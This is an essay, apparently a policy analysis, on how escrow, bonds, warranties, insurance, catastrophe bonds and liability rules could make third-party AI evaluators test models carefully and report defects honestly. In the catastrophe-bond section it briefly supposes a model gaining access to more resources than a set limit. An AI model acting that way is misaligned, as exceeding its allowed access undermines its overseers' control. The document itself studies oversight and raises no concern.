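| Escrow | The developer, out of the fee | Harm or a failed re-check | An arbitrator | The sum is small and the evaluator has to wait |
| Clawback | The evaluator, which repays part of the fee | Harm or a failed re-check | An arbitrator or court | The evaluator has spent the money |
| Performance bond | A surety company, which then pursues the evaluator | The evaluator doesn't do the agreed work | The surety, then a court | Small evaluators can't get one |
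| Warranty | The evaluator | A promise about the work proves false | An arbitrator or court | The contract disclaims it |
| Professional liability cover | An insurer, for a premium from the evaluator | Someone sues the evaluator for negligence | The insurer, then a court | The evaluator has little left to lose |
| Cover for the developer, with inspections | An insurer, for a premium from the developer | The developer owes damages | The insurer, then a court | The insurer inspects too lightly |

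The developer shouldn't receive any money the evaluator forfeits. If it did, it would gain by blaming the evaluator for every accident, and the threat of blame would give it more influence over the report. The contract could send the money to people the model had harmed, or to a fund for re-checks.

With a surety bond, a surety company guarantees that the evaluator will do the work, pays up to a fixed sum if it doesn't, and then tries to recover what it paid from the evaluator. The company therefore has a reason to examine the evaluator's record before agreeing. But it may ask a small organisation to deposit the full amount as security, and Koivula and Tlaie describe many assessors as small and vulnerable to financial dependence on developers. A non-profit such as METR takes no fee that could be withheld. A donor or central fund could post a bond for it, but then the donor or fund would lose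 the money, and the non-profit would be worse off only if it also lost future support after a failed re-check.

An evaluator could give a warranty that it spent twenty days on the version the developer released, ran every test on an agreed list and reported every failure. It could not honestly warrant that the model is safe. Evaluators may try to avoid giving even the limited warranty. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software developers disclaim all liability in their contracts. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, but software companies still rely on them. Whoever sets standards for evaluators might therefore have to require the warranty.

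*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the usual premium for technology companies' professional cover at 0.3% to 3% of the maximum payout. At 2%, an evaluator with $2m in assets could buy $5m of cover for $100,000 a year. Victims could then collect more than the evaluator owns. But if the evaluator pays only the first $100,000 of any claim, it has less to lose than it would without insurance. Some policies also cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so an evaluator that shuts down after a disaster may leave nothing for a victim who sues four years later.

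### A stake in the harm but not in the client

Independence rules forbid a checker from having a financial interest in its client, while the 5% rule for lenders requires a financial interest in the product. These requirements are compatible if the evaluator loses money when harm occurs but gains nothing when the client does well.

Shares in the developer fail this test. Suppose an evaluator owns $300,000 of them and finds a defect. If it hides the defect and writes a favourable report, the share price rises by 10% and it gains $30,000. It also takes on a 20% chance of an accident that would cut the value of its shares by $90,000, an average loss of $18,000. It therefore gains an average of $12,000 by hiding the defect. If it instead had $300,000 in escrow, which it would forfeit after an accident, it would lose an average of $60,000 by hiding the defect.

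It is less clear whether California law allows a holdback like this. The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy bars a designated independent verification organisation from accepting terms that "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results" of its assessment. A holdback that depends only on later harm seems to comply, because the evaluator loses the money regardless of what it reported. But it also punishes an evaluator that reported the defect if the developer released the model anyway.

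The obvious correction is to take the money only if the report missed the defect. Two evaluators of the same model could then be paid different amounts because only one reported the defect, which looks a lot like payment that depends on results.

Judging the evaluator's conduct would probably be safer. After serious harm, an outside panel would ask whether the evaluator had done the agreed work and disclosed its findings, and would release the money if it had. On the earlier figures, this raises the value of care from $9,000 to $12,000 per job, because a careful evaluator never forfeits the money. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations, and could settle the question in them.

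An evaluator that can only lose money also has a reason to fail every model. Penalising inaccurate forecasts in both directions can discourage this. The evaluator states the probability that a model has a serious defect and later pays $1m times the square of its error. If 5% of models have a defect, an evaluator that says 50% every time pays $250,000 per job, while a careful one pays about $10,000.

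However, an evaluator that makes only a quick check and gives an honest forecast pays about $38,000, so the scheme's reward for careful work is less than $30,000. Someone also has to find out the truth about each model, including those the developer never released. SB 813 might also forbid the payment, because it depends on what the evaluator reported.

### Boilers and the insurer that inspects

An insurer can afford a much larger loss than an evaluator. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. The next year businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected customers' boilers, and the company paid if one later exploded.

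The boiler's owner still chose and paid the inspector, much as AI developers choose and pay evaluators. But the inspector worked for the insurer, which paid for damage from explosions, so an inspector who passed a cracked boiler to please a customer could cost the insurer far more than the premium. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) cites boiler policies as an example of insurance that depends on inspections and costs more when the risk is higher.

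Boilers later became much safer, but better steel, better designs and state safety codes also helped, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Boilers were also easier to inspect than AI models. An engineer could see corrosion, and explosions happened often enough for insurers to learn which designs failed.

### Do insurers reduce risk or only price it?

The evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became 30% safer. Pollution cover sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about small, frequent spills, but companies insured against large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks appear to have taken more care.

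Nuclear insurers inspect plants and charge more for badly run ones. Three Mile Island already had such an insurer when it suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. The industry then set up its own inspection body and a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), which requires its members to join the inspection body. Safety has improved greatly since, but federal regulators can also revoke a plant's licence, so the improvement can't be credited to insurers alone.

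Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and computer failures, is the closest comparison with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that it did little to reduce customers' overall risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, partly because customers and brokers objected to anything more intrusive. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

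Some insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down which safeguards had been missing, in case a court later saw the record.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication standard.

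Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, despite two large attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. This shows that they can price the total risk, but not that they reduce it, since an insurer could also make money by charging every careless company a high enough premium. Trout argues that crude prices still discourage companies from taking on too much risky business. That may be true, but it doesn't make an evaluator more careful.

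### What AI insurers offer and exclude in 2026

General insurers are removing AI risks from ordinary policies, while specialist insurers sell cover for them separately. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of standard AI exclusions. Insurers lack data on how often AI systems fail and how much the failures cost, so CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents.

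Start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sell insurance specifically for AI. Much of the demand comes from young companies whose business customers don't yet trust their products. Trout, who works for AIUC, reports that the largest developers can't get enough cover. Insurers have balked at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern much smaller harms than the disasters experts fear. AIUC did not fund Trout's research, but it would benefit if governments made AI insurance compulsory.

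An evaluator with ordinary professional insurance may lose coverage for the only work it does if its insurer adds a broad AI exclusion.

### Letting insurers choose the evaluator

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes replacing developer-chosen verifiers with mandatory liability insurance. It argues that an insurer would risk its own capital on its judgement, because if it passed a dangerous model to win a customer, it would have to pay for the resulting accident.

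Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield argue in Fortune (2026) that licensed verifiers should come before insurance. They say insurers have no trusted outside assessment on which to base a price, and that licensed verifiers would make insurance possible. The two proposals can be combined. An insurer could hire a licensed evaluator before agreeing to cover a model, when it has good reason to want an accurate assessment. After selling the policy, the insurer might prefer to keep bad findings private, so the evaluator would still need the right to publish.

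Insurers and evaluators can have ties to each other. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that an AIUC co-founder sits on METR's board. If AIUC priced cover using METR's findings, readers of both organisations' work would need to know about the board seat.

Mandatory insurance also needs to be backed by liability, as comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out. A developer that would never have to pay victims has little to insure. California's SB 53, a transparency law, caps penalties at $1m even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

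### The nuclear model

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes to treat AI disasters much as American law treats nuclear accidents. Developers of the most advanced models would be solely liable for certain catastrophes, which Trout calls "Critical AI Occurrences", whether or not they had been careless. The law would cap what a developer owed and require it to carry insurance.

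A liability cap may add little carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay. Trout would set the cap well above that limit. American nuclear law instead ties its cap to the most insurance the industry can buy, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

This model would remove evaluators' liability to victims of those disasters, since only developers would be liable. An evaluator would then share the loss only if its contract required it to, for instance a contract with the insurer that hired it.

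Trout expects little from a rule that makes many companies carry about $100m of insurance for all sorts of harm. Insurers would wait to learn about the risk from claims, and the largest companies would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. A better rule would require only a few leading developers to carry at least $2bn of cover for specific catastrophes, and would ban captives.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, so $300m of cover would cost $18m to $30m a year. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500m. Developers would then have to form a mutual insurer, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk through a joint pool.

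A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would reduce competition to be lenient, because the other members would help pay for an accident at a careless developer. Trout thinks the mutual would be independent enough because no single developer would control its board. But all its members might prefer mild standards, particularly if courts judged each developer by what the rest of the industry did. Trout accepts that a dominant insurer could then profit from keeping standards low, which is one reason to prefer holding developers liable without proof of carelessness.

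Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that making AI companies share liability for each other's disasters could lead them to form a mutual insurer voluntarily, as many large American law firms have done. The history of nuclear power gives some reason to doubt this. From 1975, American operators had to help pay for serious accidents at other companies' plants, but they owed the money only after an accident happened. They didn't build an effective system for inspecting each other until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

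The nuclear comparison also depends on agreeing what counts as an accident. Instruments can detect a radiation leak, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which "AI incidents" a policy covers. A company that has been hacked may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or whose model it was.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could cover losses that insurers won't. With a catastrophe bond, they put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets. A developer pays them interest every year. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money helps pay for the damage.

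AI Frontiers calculates that if investors expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and demand an extra four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk, developers would pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered each year. Five developers each paying $10m a year could then support $350m to $500m of cover. Investors might ask for more, because a disaster large enough to trigger the bond would probably also cut the value of their AI shares.

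Waiting for a court to award damages before paying out is accurate but slow. Paying out after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more resources than a set limit, is faster, but the event may not correspond to real harm. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

Under the proposal, developers with better safety scores would pay less interest. Evaluators would help produce those scores, which AI Frontiers compares to credit ratings. The comparison is a little worrying, because if a score was wrong, investors would lose money but the evaluators wouldn't.

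Evaluators could instead hold a small part of the bond. If the evaluator in the first example put its $300,000 holdback into the bond, it would lose the money in a covered disaster and otherwise earn interest, however well the developer's business did. The interest rate would have to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the evaluator could earn more by giving the developer a worse score. This arrangement would satisfy the independence test, but $300,000 is still too little to pay for careful work.

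### Losses too large or too similar to insure

Insurance works best when an insurer has many customers whose losses are unrelated. *Investigating an Insurance for AI Startup* gives the example of an insurer that charges £100 for flood cover, faces a 10% chance of paying £600 on each policy and has no reserves. With ten policies it has a 26% chance of going bankrupt, because two floods are enough. With 100 policies, the chance that at least a fifth of the homes flood is only 0.2%.

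AI insurers may not get that protection. There are only a few leading developers, and thousands of companies may use the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims from all of them at once. The claims could also be very large. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10bn, and elsewhere says commercial insurers can cover at most $20bn.

Poor data is a less serious objection, because insurers can sometimes estimate rare risks. By the 1970s, American nuclear insurers charged premiums that implied one serious incident for every 400 or so years of running a reactor. That was roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, and a price based on last year's AI models may be wrong for this year's.

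*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, for harms that no insurer could cover. The fee would depend on a survey of experts, who would be paid more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. This payment rule is similar to peer prediction for data labellers.

Developers would have a reason to understate their own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. They would also have a reason to exaggerate their competitors' risks, so most of the experts would have to be outsiders. Evaluators who didn't depend on developers for work would be obvious candidates. The fee's clear advantage over every other arrangement here is that developers pay before a disaster. This matters because neither an insurer nor a government could pay compensation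 if a disaster killed everyone.

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* favours punitive damages, which make a company pay more than the victim lost. A court could use them after a small accident that might easily have been much worse. Trout doubts that courts could estimate the connection between the small accident and the worse one well enough to tell developers what to fix.

### Which harms suit which remedy

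A holdback can work for small, frequent failures that are easy to trace. Suppose four in ten customer service models have a fault that causes $500,000 of wrong refunds within six months. Careful testing costs an extra $50,000 and raises the chance of finding the fault by 60 percentage points. With $300,000 in escrow for six months, careful testing saves the evaluator $72,000 on average, which is more than it costs. It is still worthwhile if reporting a fault loses the evaluator $50,000 of future business. An insurer would also see enough of these failures to learn which evaluators did good work.

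Professional liability insurance suits accidents that evaluators cause themselves, such as the breaches during Irregular's tests. This is because people usually notice these accidents quickly, the evaluator's mistake is fairly easy to identify, and an insurer can check before a test whether the evaluator has isolated its systems.

For larger harms, such as a cyberattack that costs a few hundred million dollars, it makes more sense to insure the developer and let the insurer hire the evaluator. The evaluator still can't pay for the damage, but its client is now the insurer, which wants to know about defects before it sets the premium.

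If a missed defect could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator can't afford a holdback, bond or insurance policy large enough to make careful work profitable. The buyer has to check the work directly by repeating tests, inspecting logs and confirming that the evaluator reported every failure, and can use the money in escrow to penalise skipped work. If a second team finds an attack that the first one missed, the first team may have been unlucky rather than lazy, so the buyer may do better to pay a third team to keep looking than to take the first team's fee.
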